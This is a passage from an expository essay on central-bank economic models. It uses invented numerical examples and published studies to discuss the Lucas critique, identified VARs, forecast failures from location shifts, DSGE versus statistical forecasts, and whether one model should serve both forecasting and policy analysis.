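To predict how a new rule will change behaviour, economists need a theory of what people will expect. Under rational expectations, an idea that Lucas took from John Muth, people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. They still make mistakes, but not systematic ones. A modeller can then calculate what people will expect under a rule that the central bank has never tried, provided that people understand the rule. In the example, this assumption lets the modeller replace −0.5 with −0.25 before the bank has reversed any rate rises.

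Lucas used an example from tax policy to show that the difference could be large. Economists had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' demand for equipment, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions and then withdraw them, which gives firms a reason to buy while the credit lasts. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculated that a credit available every other year would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was absent for five years on average and then lasted for one year would have about 4.5 times the effect. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce them somewhat.

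The Phillips curve is a more familiar case for central banks. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they think their own price has risen relative to others:

*output = normal output + b × share × (price level − expected price level)*

*share = variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)*

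If both variances are 1, sellers attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own market. If more erratic monetary policy raises the variance of the general price level to 3, they attribute only a quarter, so the same surprise raises output by half as much. A steady increase in inflation that everyone expects does not raise output. Yet an econometrician with data from a period of stable policy would find what looked like a dependable trade-off, and might advise the government to accept more inflation in return for permanently higher output.

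The practical importance of this problem is less certain than its logic. Heckman calls the evidence that policy changes shift the coefficients of macroeconomic models mixed at best, whereas the supply shocks of the 1970s clearly disturbed them. Chatelain and Ralf note that economists who looked for shifts in several important equations between 1960 and about 1980 found little change. They add that a stable regression does not prove that the underlying relationships are unchanged. If the bank in the example weakened its response from 1.5 to 1.2 while the effect of interest rates strengthened from −0.5 to −0.67, the regression coefficient would still be 0.167.

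Chatelain and Ralf also think that Lucas overstated his case by treating a difficult identification problem as impossible. In their view, deriving a model from the decisions of households and firms does not solve the problem, because the modeller still has to separate cause from response in the data. Their criticism of Lucas seems right for the rate-setting example, where a single episode of the bank departing from its rule would be enough to separate cause from response. It is a weaker answer to the problem of expectations, since no past episode shows how people will behave under a rule they have never experienced.

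### Small departures from past policy

Central banks rarely announce a new rule. They more often choose between interest rates of, say, 4% and 4.25%, and the econometrician Christopher Sims argued that statistical models can help with such choices. Sims (1980) called the identifying assumptions in large models "incredible" but accepted that the models were useful for forecasting and policy analysis. In *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?* (1986), Sims answered yes, if the modeller adds assumptions about which movements in the interest rate are causes and which are responses. Every model used for decisions needs such assumptions, which are always uncertain. Sims thought vector autoregressions (VARs) had the advantage of letting the modeller measure this uncertainty.

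An identified VAR is one that includes such assumptions. In the invented economy, it would add a policy shock to the bank's rule:

*r = 1.5 × s + policy shock*

To study a rate gap of 3.25 when price pressure is 2, the modeller adds a policy shock of 0.25 and finds that inflation will be 0.125 points lower than usual. For a path lasting several periods, the modeller adds the shock needed in each period to keep the rate on that path. People in the model still expect the old rule, so each departure surprises them.

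Eric Leeper and Tao Zha defended this method in 2003 for what they called modest policy interventions. If a departure is small and brief enough to look like the ordinary variation in past policy, the public has no reason to suspect a new rule. Expectations about the rule then stay the same, and so do the relationships that the VAR summarises. The Lucas critique remains true but has little practical effect on the answer.

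The defence weakens as departures become larger or last longer. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers the assumption most strained when the shocks are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people may take such a pattern as evidence of a new policy. The direction matters even when each shock is small. If policy shocks are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that eight in a row have the same sign is 1 in 128, so bond traders would probably notice such a run, though households might not.

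Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this limit when they used a VAR estimated on data through 2005 to calculate the best path for the US federal funds rate over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. The recommended policy was much tighter than the one the Federal Reserve followed and would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that this makes it less credible that the public would have kept being surprised. They also calculated a path that the Federal Reserve would announce in advance. When they treated their best estimates of the model's coefficients as exact, the announced path differed in both shape and sign from the one based on surprises.

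A VAR identified in this way is therefore a reasonable tool for judging a quarter-point change at one meeting, but a poor one for deciding whether the bank should respond half as strongly to inflation from now on, or hold its rate near zero for three years whatever happens. For those questions, the bank needs a model that includes how expectations respond to policy, and the answers will depend heavily on whether that part is right.

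### What follows for the choice of model

A policy model needs an estimate of the interest rate's effects, and accurate forecasts cannot replace it. The estimate can come from a DSGE model, a semi-structural model or an identified VAR, depending on how far the bank plans to depart from its past behaviour. A model can be called structural and still give a wrong estimate. The last of the four equations in the table fits the past perfectly and could be given a theoretical justification, but it has the wrong sign.

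The bank can still use one model for the forecast and another for policy analysis. With price pressure at 2, the regression correctly forecasts 0.5 under the usual rule. In a separate policy model, one extra point has an effect of −0.5. Adding this to the forecast gives 0, the true answer for a rate gap of 4. The bank does not need to know the value of *s*, because the forecast already accounts for price pressure. Later work has turned this sum into a general method for combining estimated policy effects with a forecast from any source.

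The calculation works only if the forecast assumes the usual rule and the extra point is too small to change expectations about that rule. If the bank adopts *r* = 0.5*s*, the regression's forecast is wrong even before anyone adds a policy effect to it, and the forecaster has to adapt the model to the new rule or wait for new data.

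## Why a model built for policy can forecast badly

A model can estimate the effect of an interest rate rise well and still forecast inflation badly. One reason is estimation error, since each coefficient estimated from limited data adds some noise to the forecast. Another is that the equations may contain false restrictions taken from economic theory. The third, and often the most damaging, is a location shift, which is a lasting change in a variable's average level or growth rate.

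### Noise from true relationships

Suppose import prices affect inflation with a true coefficient of 0.1, but the data are so limited that the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If import price growth has a variance of 1, using the estimate adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the average squared forecast error, while leaving import prices out adds only 0.1², or 0.01. A forecaster should therefore leave them out, at least until more data bring the standard error below 0.1, but a policymaker who wants to know how a stronger pound affects inflation has to keep them in.

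In *Economic theory and forecasting*, Giacomini (2015) points out that a theoretical restriction may fail to improve a forecast even if it is correct, and may help even if it is only roughly correct. Theory can reduce noise as well as add to it. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) estimated 36 parameters for a well-known DSGE model of the US economy, whereas an unrestricted VAR with the same seven data series and four lags has 203 coefficients. Estimation error is therefore a greater danger for an unrestricted VAR than for a DSGE model, where the larger risk is that the theory is wrong. A VAR's size matters less once the forecaster shrinks the coefficients, but small Bayesian VARs still often forecast inflation slightly better than large ones in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023).

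A precise estimate of a variable's effect does not help a forecaster who cannot predict the variable. Pesaran and Smith added oil prices to an equation for UK inflation. The estimated effect of the oil price change in the same quarter was almost four times its standard error, but the estimate for the previous quarter's change was only 1.4 times its standard error. Oil prices clearly matter for British inflation, but a forecaster does not know next quarter's oil price. They compare this with earthquakes, which scientists can explain but cannot predict the timing of.

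### Restrictions that do not fit the data

The Bank of England's models contain several doubtful restrictions. In 2004 the Bank replaced its 1999 semi-structural model with BEQM, which had a DSGE core. Hendry and Muellbauer (2017) point out in *The future of macroeconomics* that BEQM ruled out any effect of housing wealth on consumption. BEQM's consumption equation had a typical error of about 1%, compared with 0.6% in the 1999 model, although the two models defined consumption slightly differently.

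The Bank of England's model BEQM assumed that consumption, investment and exports would return to long-run paths derived from theory. The Bank's own tests suggested that the gaps between the actual figures and these paths were not temporary. A model of this kind keeps forecasting a return to the long-run paths, even though that return may never happen.

### When the average moves

A small invented model shows what happens when the long-run path was once right but has changed:

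*inflation next period = 2 + 0.5 × (inflation now − 2) − 0.3 × rate gap*

The rate gap is again the interest rate minus its neutral level. When the rate gap is zero, inflation in the model moves halfway back to 2% each period. Staff estimated the model when inflation averaged 2%, but the average has since risen to 4%. Inflation is now 4% and, without shocks, will stay there.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
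|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model's forecast | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| "No change" forecast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Actual inflation if the rate gap is 1 in period 0 only | 3.7 | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Model's forecast if the rate gap is 1 in period 0 only | 2.7 | 2.35 | 2.18 |

The "no change" forecast is right every time. If staff rerun the model each period from the latest figure, it always forecasts 3%, which is 1 point too low. Yet the model's estimate of the effect of the rate rise is exactly right. In both the model and the economy, the rise lowers inflation by 0.3 points in period 1, 0.15 in period 2 and about 0.08 in period 3.

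Multiplying out the brackets shows why. The model's equation has a constant of 1, the true equation now has a constant of 2, and everything else is the same.

Forecasters can repair such a model with an intercept correction, which means adding the latest error to the next forecast. Here the correction raises the model's forecast from 3% to 4%, and keeping it in place gives 4% in later periods too. But when the first error appears, forecasters cannot tell from one observation whether a one-off shock or a location shift caused it. Suppose inflation was at 2%, the model forecast 2% and the outcome was 3%. Inflation will next fall to 2.5% if the cause was a one-off shock, or rise to 3.5% if the average has moved to 4%. The corrected forecast is 3.5% in both cases, so it is right after a location shift but one point too high after a one-off shock.

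The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to make this kind of judgement in March 2022. Its DSGE model attributed most of the rise in US inflation to a large cost-push shock in the second quarter of 2021, meaning a rise in prices that demand does not explain. Such shocks had faded in the past, so Del Negro, Gleich and colleagues (2022) expected quarterly inflation to be close to 2% by the middle of 2023. *The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a later review of the model's record, acknowledges that its inflation forecasts from December 2021 and June 2022 were too low, and suggests that the cost-push shocks after the pandemic may have lasted longer than earlier ones. Inflation eventually fell, so the shift was not permanent, but the model made the same kind of error by forecasting a return to the old average too soon.

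### Does a forecast failure discredit a policy model?

The econometricians Michael Clements, David Hendry and Grayham Mizon argued that a forecast failure need not refute a policy model. In the example, the constant changed but the effect of the interest rate did not, so a bank that discarded the model would lose a correct estimate of what its policy does. According to Clements and Hendry's theory of forecasting, which Hendry and Muellbauer summarise, poor estimation and badly chosen variables make forecasts less precise, but forecasts fail systematically only if something has shifted since the forecaster estimated the model.

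They also held, as Lucas had, that a model's success in forecasting is not evidence that it is suitable for policy analysis. Intercept corrections can keep even a bad model's forecasts accurate, and a change in the effect of policy can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that the average stays at 2% but the effect of the rate gap weakens from −0.3 to −0.1. If the rate gap is zero on average, the model's forecasts will still be right on average, and they will lose little accuracy while the gap stays near zero. But the model will overstate the effect of a rate rise by a factor of three.

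Edge and Gürkaynak agree that a model with no ability to forecast inflation may still give reasonable answers about alternative policies. Del Negro and colleagues, however, treat forecast accuracy as a test of a model's realism, even when forecasting is not its purpose, and see no obvious reason to trust the numbers from a model that fails this test.

Hendry also co-wrote one of the harshest critiques of the Bank of England's policy models. He does not contradict himself, because the critique is about why the models failed. He and Muellbauer argue that BEQM and the 2011 version of its successor, COMPASS, lacked features that matter for both forecasting and policy.

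Most importantly, neither model had a proper account of lending, house prices or household debt, so neither could predict how far spending would fall when banks stopped lending in 2008. The same gap affects estimates of how powerful interest rates are. Hendry and Muellbauer's work on British consumption implies that rate cuts had an unusually strong effect in 2008–10, when households had record debts relative to their incomes and could not easily borrow more. A model without debt cannot capture this. In terms of the example, both the constant and the −0.3 had changed.

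Their other main objection is to rational expectations. The assumption fails when the probabilities shift without warning. If someone replaces a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, people's expectations will be wrong until they notice.

In the invented economy, people who still believed that inflation averaged 2% would expect it to fall from 4% to 3%. At an interest rate of 5%, they would perceive an inflation-adjusted rate of 2%. If people have instead learned to expect 4% inflation, they perceive a rate of only 1%, and policy restrains spending less than the model implies. The model's mistaken average then distorts its policy advice as well as its forecast.

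The evidence for this criticism is strong but uneven on forecasting. Bank economists found that if COMPASS had existed in 2007, its forecasts would have failed badly in the financial crisis. Over 2001–13 as a whole, its GDP forecasts were less accurate than the Bank's other forecasts at every horizon, but its forecasts of inflation more than a year ahead were more accurate. The evidence on policy is less direct. Inflation responded to interest rates much faster in BEQM than in the 1999 model, although BEQM's equations generally fitted the data less well. Hendry and Muellbauer themselves call this evidence circumstantial.

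FRB/US, which is not a DSGE model, had the same problem. In 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported an FRB/US simulation in which a 20% fall in real house prices over two years reduced GDP by only 0.25% by early 2009. Like the DSGE models, FRB/US lacked the links through which falling house prices lead to bad loans, tighter credit and further falls. This suggests that the missing credit channel did more harm than the DSGE method itself.

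The defence by Clements, Hendry and Mizon holds when only the constant has shifted, so the bank has to check whether anything else has changed. If the forecast errors are about the same size whatever the interest rate does, a shift in the constant is the likelier explanation. If they grow when rates move far from neutral, the estimated effect of policy is suspect. In a crisis, the constant and the effect of policy may both change within a few quarters, which leaves little data for telling the two changes apart.

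### DSGE models against VARs and Federal Reserve staff

Until the mid-2000s, few economists thought DSGE models could forecast well enough for a central bank. Smets and Wouters (2007) changed many minds with *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*. They estimated a model on seven US data series and found that its forecasts for 1990–2004, each made using only earlier data, could compete with those of Bayesian VARs.

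Federal Reserve economists Edge, Kiley and Laforte (2009) then added the staff's own forecasts to the comparison. In *A Comparison of Forecast Performance Between Federal Reserve Staff Forecasts*, they examined more than 70 forecasts that the staff had presented to policymakers between 1996 and 2005. Forecasts from Edo, the Federal Reserve's DSGE model, were competitive with those of both the staff and the statistical models, and often better.

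Edge and Gürkaynak repeated the exercise with the Smets–Wouters DSGE model and 104 staff forecasts from 1992 to 2004. They re-estimated the model and a Bayesian VAR at each forecast date, using only the data available at the time. The Smets–Wouters model had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) for GDP growth at every horizon up to eight quarters, and for inflation at all but the shortest. They then asked how much of the actual variation in inflation and growth each set of forecasts could explain after the best linear correction for past bias.

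| Share of variation accounted for (%) | DSGE model | Bayesian VAR | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 13 | 17 | 48 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Inflation, three quarters later | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| GDP growth, current quarter | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| GDP growth, three quarters later | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Apart from the staff's estimate of current-quarter inflation, all of these forecasts were poor, so a model could beat the others by being only slightly more informative. A constant equal to the average over the period would have done about as well, though nobody could have known that average in advance. For inflation six quarters ahead, the DSGE model had an RMSE of about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, which implies a 95% range 3.6 points wide.

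The period explains much of the result. From the mid-1980s until the financial crisis, US inflation was low and mostly fluctuated at random around a steady average. Earlier research had rated the staff's inflation forecasts as excellent, but it covered years when inflation varied widely and there was more to predict. Good policy can also make inflation harder to forecast. If a central bank offsets every pressure it can foresee, only surprises move inflation, and a correct model will forecast as badly as a false one. Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasts from these calm years were a poor basis for judging models.

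The financial crisis was a more demanding test. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2013) compared real-time forecasts from the Smets–Wouters model, using data up to 2011, with the staff's forecasts and with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 private forecasters. A version with financial frictions that also used the gap between risky and safe interest rates as data compared well with Blue Chip during the recession.

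That result supports the view that leaving out credit had hurt the forecasts. But economists chose which features to add after seeing the crisis, so the test was easier than it looks. Del Negro and colleagues acknowledge this hindsight problem in the literature, to which two of the model's developers had contributed. Giacomini reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that simple statistical models and surveys generally forecast better than DSGE models.

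### The record since 2020

Forecasts published before the event cannot benefit from hindsight. The New York Fed has run its DSGE model about eight times a year since 2011, and Del Negro and colleagues compared its forecasts with surveys of private forecasters up to 2023. Before the pandemic, the model was about as accurate as the surveys for output growth and slightly less accurate for inflation. From the end of 2020, both the model and the private forecasters made errors at least twice as large as before the pandemic at all but very short horizons, and the model fell much further behind the surveys on inflation. In June 2022, the model forecast a fall in economic activity that did not happen.

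The comparison somewhat favors the private forecasters. They usually had more recent data, and the surveys combine many forecasts, which tends to improve accuracy. Both advantages existed before the pandemic, so they probably do not explain why the gap in accuracy for inflation widened so much afterward.

Simple models also forecast poorly, but some did less badly at longer horizons. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) compares ranges built around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts with ranges from an autoregression and a Bayesian VAR. Its score penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower is better. For inflation in 2020–23, forecasts made in the autumn of the year being forecast scored 0.7 for the IMF and more than 2 for both statistical models. For forecasts made in the spring of the year before, the IMF scored 14.8,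 the Bayesian VAR 9.6 and the autoregression 8.5. Expert knowledge of current events helped with forecasts a few months ahead, but not with judging how far inflation might move over the following year.

The best statistical model also depends on the period. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) tests models that summarise many variables with a few common factors and allow the size of shocks to change. These models had clear advantages over a large VAR during the financial crisis and the pandemic, but the VAR performed well in calmer years.

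### Small models and UK inflation

Pesaran and Smith tested several small models on UK inflation from the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023. The simplest used only current inflation and its latest change. Another added the same two measures for inflation abroad, weighted by Britain's trade with each country. The others could also include variables selected from a list of 52, such as wages, money, oil prices and output in China.

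One selection method was the lasso, a machine learning technique that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The other, OCMT, tests the candidate variables one at a time and keeps only those with very strong statistical support. Pesaran and Smith re-estimated every model each quarter, using data going back to 1979.

| RMSE, percentage points | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
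|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation only | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
| UK and foreign inflation | 0.79 | 1.38 | 2.99 |
| Lasso alone | 0.97 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus lasso | 0.88 | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| UK inflation, plus OCMT | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.46 |

Adding foreign inflation reduced the RMSE by about 14% one and two quarters ahead, and by 8% four quarters ahead. The lasso selected it in every sample at every horizon when its inclusion was optional. After 2020, inflation rose in all the advanced economies that Pesaran and Smith examined, so a model with only domestic variables lacked useful information. The equation with UK and foreign inflation was also more accurate than the Bank of England's published forecasts at one and two quarters, and about as accurate at four.

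Adding many more variables did not reliably improve the forecasts. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the model that combined foreign inflation with the lasso used about 16 variables on average, and its RMSE was more than twice that of the model with four. Estimation error would produce this pattern.

The best result at four quarters is less impressive than it looks because it came largely from one very high forecast for the second quarter of 2022, after OCMT had suddenly selected 12 extra variables. The test covers only 13 quarters, and the errors in neighbouring quarters are related, so Pesaran and Smith did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. At four quarters every method had an RMSE of about 2.5 percentage points or more, when the inflation target was 2%. Most of the methods nearly tied, which is weak evidence of which would forecast best in future.

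### Machine learning

More flexible machine learning methods have had mixed results. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) tested time-series foundation models, large neural networks trained on many data series so that they can forecast a new one without first being estimated on it. The two best models did about as well as a Bayesian VAR and a factor model from January 2020 to December 2022, excluding the first months of the pandemic. But the networks' training data included the pandemic, so a forecaster at the time might not have matched their results.

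*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It applies an adaptive machine learning method to microdata, the detailed records behind the national totals, and compares the forecasts with those from a model that uses only past inflation. From 2015 to 2019, the simple model was more accurate at every horizon up to 24 months. From 2020 to 2024, the machine learning model was more accurate at 23 of the 24 horizons, with a gain of about 40% at the longest.

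Neither model predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–22. The machine learning model did better because it forecast a gradual decline in 2023–24, while the simple model forecast that inflation would stay high. The simple model treated a temporary rise as lasting, which was the opposite of the New York Fed's mistake. Detailed data seem to have helped in estimating how quickly the shock would fade, which an intercept correction cannot do.

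As inflation became steadier towards the end of the sample, the simple model again began to forecast more accurately than the machine learning model. A central bank that chose between the two by their accuracy over the previous five years would have been using the simple model at the start of 2020, just before the machine learning model became the better one.

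## Arguments for using one model for both jobs

Many central bankers would use a single model if they could. In *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?*, Faust (2005), then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, notes that they regularly regret having to rely on several. Faust agrees that one consistent model would ideally serve every purpose, but considers it a mistake to force the models of the time into that role. The first argument for a single model is that a central bank cannot forecast the economy without assuming something about its own decisions.

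### The interest rate in the forecast

Next year's inflation depends partly on this year's interest rates, so a forecaster needs a view of what the bank will do and what effect that will have, and a policy model contains both. Knowing the bank's plans also seems to make forecasts more accurate. Coroneo cites research that attributes the Federal Reserve's past advantage in forecasting inflation to its knowledge of its own intentions. Financial markets had to predict both the shocks to the economy and the Federal Reserve's response.

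Central banks usually assume that interest rates will stay constant, follow the path that financial markets expect, or follow a path set by the bank's own model or staff. The invented economy in which next year's inflation gap is *s* − 0.5*r* shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the staff estimate price pressure, *s*, at 2, and the rate gap, *r*, is now 1. Financial markets know that the bank's rule is *r* = 1.5*s*, but they think price pressure is only 1, so they expect a rate gap of 1.5.

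| Assumption about interest rates | Rate gap | Forecast inflation gap | Forecast in a scenario with price pressure of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Market-implied | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| The bank's own rule | 3, or 4.5 in the scenario | 0.5 | 0.75 |

All the forecasts use the same correct equation. But if the bank follows its rule, inflation will be 0.5 points above target, and the only accurate forecast will be the one that assumes the rule.

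Assuming a constant interest rate is simple, but Coroneo points out that the assumption is least realistic in turbulent times, when the bank most needs a good forecast. It also becomes less realistic as the forecast gets longer. If inflation rises and the interest rate does not, the inflation-adjusted rate falls, which stimulates demand and raises inflation further. The forecast then shows inflation climbing further than any central bank would allow.

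The ECB and the Bank of England base their forecasts on the interest rate path that markets expect. In the example, this combines the staff's view of price pressure with an interest rate that makes sense only on the markets' view. Markets are also often wrong about policy. Coroneo shows that in 2010–11 they expected the Bank of England to raise rates, but it did not. In more recent years, they repeatedly expected looser policy than the Bank delivered. Coroneo adds that the market path may not suit scenarios, which can call for a different policy response. In the example, the market-implied forecast for the scenario is 1.5 points higher than the forecast that assumes the bank's own rule.

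Coroneo reported in April 2025 that the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden let policy respond within the forecast. This makes the interest rate consistent with the rest of the forecast, but not necessarily with what the committee intends. If the committee in the example plans to bring inflation exactly to target, it will choose a rate gap of 4, and the staff's forecast of 0.5 will be wrong.

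Some central banks avoid publishing the path they expect their interest rate to follow because people might take it as a promise. Sims (2007), in *Monetary Policy Models*, replied that a published path can prevent misunderstanding. A bank that raises rates to fight inflation usually expects to lower them later, and if it has said so, the public is less likely to see the cut as weaker resolve against inflation. The economist Gregory Mankiw objected that a committee would find it much harder to agree on a whole path than on one rate. Sims thought that in practice members would discuss only the level of the rate and how fast it should change. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, has published its path since 2005. Canova, Furlanetto and colleagues (2019), in *Review of Macro Modelling for Policy Purposes at Norges Bank*, concluded that neither worry had proved justified, although the bank did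 not yet have a monetary policy committee with outside members.

A forecaster therefore needs a view of policy, but that view can come from a separate model. Staff who use two models risk counting the policy response twice. In the example, a regression of inflation on price pressure alone forecasts an inflation gap of 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. The regression contains no interest rate, but its forecast already includes the effect of the bank raising the rate gap to 3 as usual. If the staff mistook it for a constant-rate forecast and subtracted the effect of a 2-point rise, they would get −0.5 and might advise the committee to raise rates by less.

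Staff who know which interest rate path each forecast assumes can avoid this. They can add 1 point to the regression's forecast to get the correct constant-rate figure of 1.5. A change of rule is harder to handle with two models, because the policy model must then show how people's expectations would change and how that would alter the whole forecast.

### Making the numbers add up

A central bank forecasts dozens of variables, and many of them are linked by definition. Suppose consumption makes up 60% of GDP, and the staff have two models, each with component forecasts that add up to its GDP forecast.

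| Growth, % | Consumption | Other spending | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Equal average of A and B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| A for consumption, B for other spending, average for GDP | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, the staff forecast each variable with whichever method has the best record for it. The component forecasts imply GDP growth of 0.6%, less than half the GDP forecast beside them. Pesaran and Smith warn that averaging forecasts of many variables can produce this kind of inconsistency. An equal average avoids it in this example, but Faust notes that an average of very different models may not correspond to any coherent account of the economy.

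Sir Jon Cunliffe told Parliament in 2023 that the model "keeps us honest", and this applies to the Monetary Policy Committee's judgements as well as its arithmetic. A member who wants a lower inflation forecast has to give a reason, such as more spare capacity, and then accept what that reason implies for unemployment and wages.

This discipline is valuable, but committee members who can choose several judgements at once can usually find a consistent set that leads to the forecast they want. Pesaran and Smith observe that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts two years ahead are always close to 2%, and suggest that the Bank might fear for its credibility if it published anything else. But a committee that sets policy to meet its target should often produce such forecasts too, so they don't prove bias.

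Consistency can also spread a mistake. Faust's example comes from SIGMA, a DSGE model at the Federal Reserve. Like most such models at the time, it assumed that the expected change in the exchange rate equals the difference between interest rates at home and abroad, which the data contradict. In the standard version, an unexpected 1-point rise in US interest rates strengthens the dollar at first and worsens the trade balance. When Federal Reserve economists added a small but lasting departure of about 0.16 percentage points from the assumption, the dollar weakened from the start and the trade balance improved. The path of output hardly changed because trade is a small part of the US economy, but the effect on output could be larger in a more open economy.

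Faust writes that experienced users of older models could confine a known problem to one part of the model. This is harder in a DSGE model because its parts are tightly linked. A bank can instead adjust forecasts from several sources until they satisfy the accounting identities and a few agreed economic relationships. The result is less consistent than a complete model, but one bad equation can't distort the rest as much. The Bank of England relies on more than one model; its governor, Andrew Bailey, said "We do not have a single model" in evidence published by the UK Parliament in 2023.

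### Explaining the forecast

A committee has to tell the public why it changed interest rates. A structural model can help by dividing a change in the forecast into the effects of different causes, such as weaker foreign demand and higher energy prices. Norges Bank uses its DSGE model, NEMO, to explain changes in its interest rate path in this way. If the forecast came from an average of 20 regressions or an opaque machine learning model, the staff would need another way to explain the change.

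Faust also sees a benefit inside the bank. Psychologists have found that people judge the same probability differently depending on the story that comes with it. For example, a 5% chance of recession may seem more serious if someone adds that consumer confidence has fallen. With a central model, each meeting starts from a similar set of stories, which makes it easier to see what has changed and to learn from past mistakes.

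However, a flawed model can give a wrong explanation. When Canova and colleagues reviewed NEMO, the staff estimated it with 26 data series and 26 shocks. With so many shocks, a model can generally account for whatever happens. The reviewers doubted that 26 separate forces drive the Norwegian economy and thought that many of the shocks absorbed errors in the equations. They also worried that supply shocks played only a small part in NEMO, even though Norwegian growth and inflation tend to move in opposite directions, which suggests these shocks matter. A bank that mistakes a supply shock for a demand shock can give the public a clear, detailed but wrong explanation.

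A bank can also use one model to produce a forecast and another to explain it. Staff can take a forecast from a statistical model and work out which shocks would make a structural model produce the same figures. If the shocks are implausibly large, there is probably a problem with either the forecast or the structural model. A bank that uses one model for both jobs cannot make this comparison.

### One core model at Norges Bank

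Models take years to build, and a small central bank may only have the resources for one large one. At the time of the review, Norges Bank's monetary policy department had 54 people, seven of whom worked on monetary policy models in the modelling unit. Senior managers were interested in more models for particular questions, but the bank did not have enough staff to maintain a second full-scale policy model.

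Canova and colleagues endorsed the choice of one core model. Policymakers get to know its strengths and faults, and staff can reuse work done for earlier decisions. The housing and oil sectors that Norges Bank had added to NEMO later helped its staff analyse the fall in oil prices in 2014–15 and the house price boom of 2016. A bank with several models has to decide which to use each time, and its reasoning may become less consistent from year to year.

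The reviewers worried most that everyone would see the economy "through one lens". Norges Bank used NEMO to calculate the best interest rate path, and a path tailored closely to one model can perform badly if the economy works differently from the model. In 2016 the model pointed to lower interest rates while house prices were booming, and senior managers doubted that it dealt properly with risks to the financial system.

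They therefore recommended smaller models as cross-checks, including Bayesian VARs with enough assumptions to identify the effects of shocks. They also suggested comparing NEMO's interest rate path with simple policy rules and testing those rules in other models. Norges Bank was about to set up a committee with two outside members, and the staff could show them the results of the cross-checks if they had a different model in mind or questioned the whole approach, as they might.

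This endorsement is qualified, and the reviewers were not entirely independent. One of the four was a researcher at Norges Bank, and another, Frank Smets, had helped develop the type of model they were judging. The reviewers met with the bank for two days. They recommended that it start evaluating NEMO's forecasts using the data available when each forecast was made, so they could not have based their support on the results of such evaluations.

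Norges Bank produced its short-term forecasts with a system separate from NEMO, which averages many statistical models. The staff then fed these forecasts into NEMO. Managers particularly valued the separate system. The review is therefore better evidence for organising the work around one model than for using only one.

### Sims's case for probability models

Christopher Sims also wanted to bring the two jobs together. For *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (2002), he interviewed staff and a few policymakers at the Riksbank, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. Forecasts by specialists in different parts of the economy were important at all four. The banks also had large policy models, but Sims argued that these were no longer probability models of the data.

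A probability model assigns a probability to every possible combination of outcomes for its variables. Economists can then calculate the probability the model gave to what actually happened and compare it with the probabilities other models gave. The equations of FRB/US were estimated separately. Together they implied probabilities for the whole economy, but Sims found no published account of anyone calculating these and checking them against the data.

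Every model makes errors, and Sims argued that without probabilities there is no objective way to tell whether they are larger than they should be. He also argued that policymakers need probabilities to know how reliable a model's results are, so that they can weigh those results against their own judgement. In *Improving Monetary Policy Models*, he added that a probability model should be able to include judgement as another source of uncertain information.

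Separate probabilities for each quarter are not enough to work out the chance of an event that spans several quarters. If GDP has a 20% chance of falling in each of the next two quarters, the chance that it falls in both is 4% if the two falls are unrelated, but 20% if they always happen together. A probability model can supply the right figure. It can also show how uncertain a forecast would be under an interest rate policy the bank has not followed, which past forecast errors cannot do.

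A policy model of this kind would have to fit the data as a forecasting model does, so one model might do both jobs. In 2007 Sims cited the Riksbank's DSGE model, RAMSES, as a sign that this was becoming possible. The bank's staff had estimated it as a whole on 15 data series, with 21 shocks and 51 parameters, and had just begun to use it as their central model. Sims predicted that the Bank of England's BEQM would probably be the last model of the older kind.

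This was only partly right. The Bank of England replaced BEQM with COMPASS, which it estimates as a whole. But the Federal Reserve still uses FRB/US, and Canova and colleagues report that the ECB later built a similar model for the euro area. By 2019 they also described the Riksbank as using a suite of models.

DSGE models need some mechanism to make spending and prices adjust slowly, such as habits or the cost of changing investment plans. Sims himself expected that different mechanisms would fit the data about equally well but imply different effects of monetary policy on people's welfare. If so, the data could support a model's forecasts without showing that its policy advice is right. Sims's two reasons also apply to any model that policymakers rely on, but a bank could satisfy them with two probability models instead of one.

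### Faust's case for keeping the jobs apart

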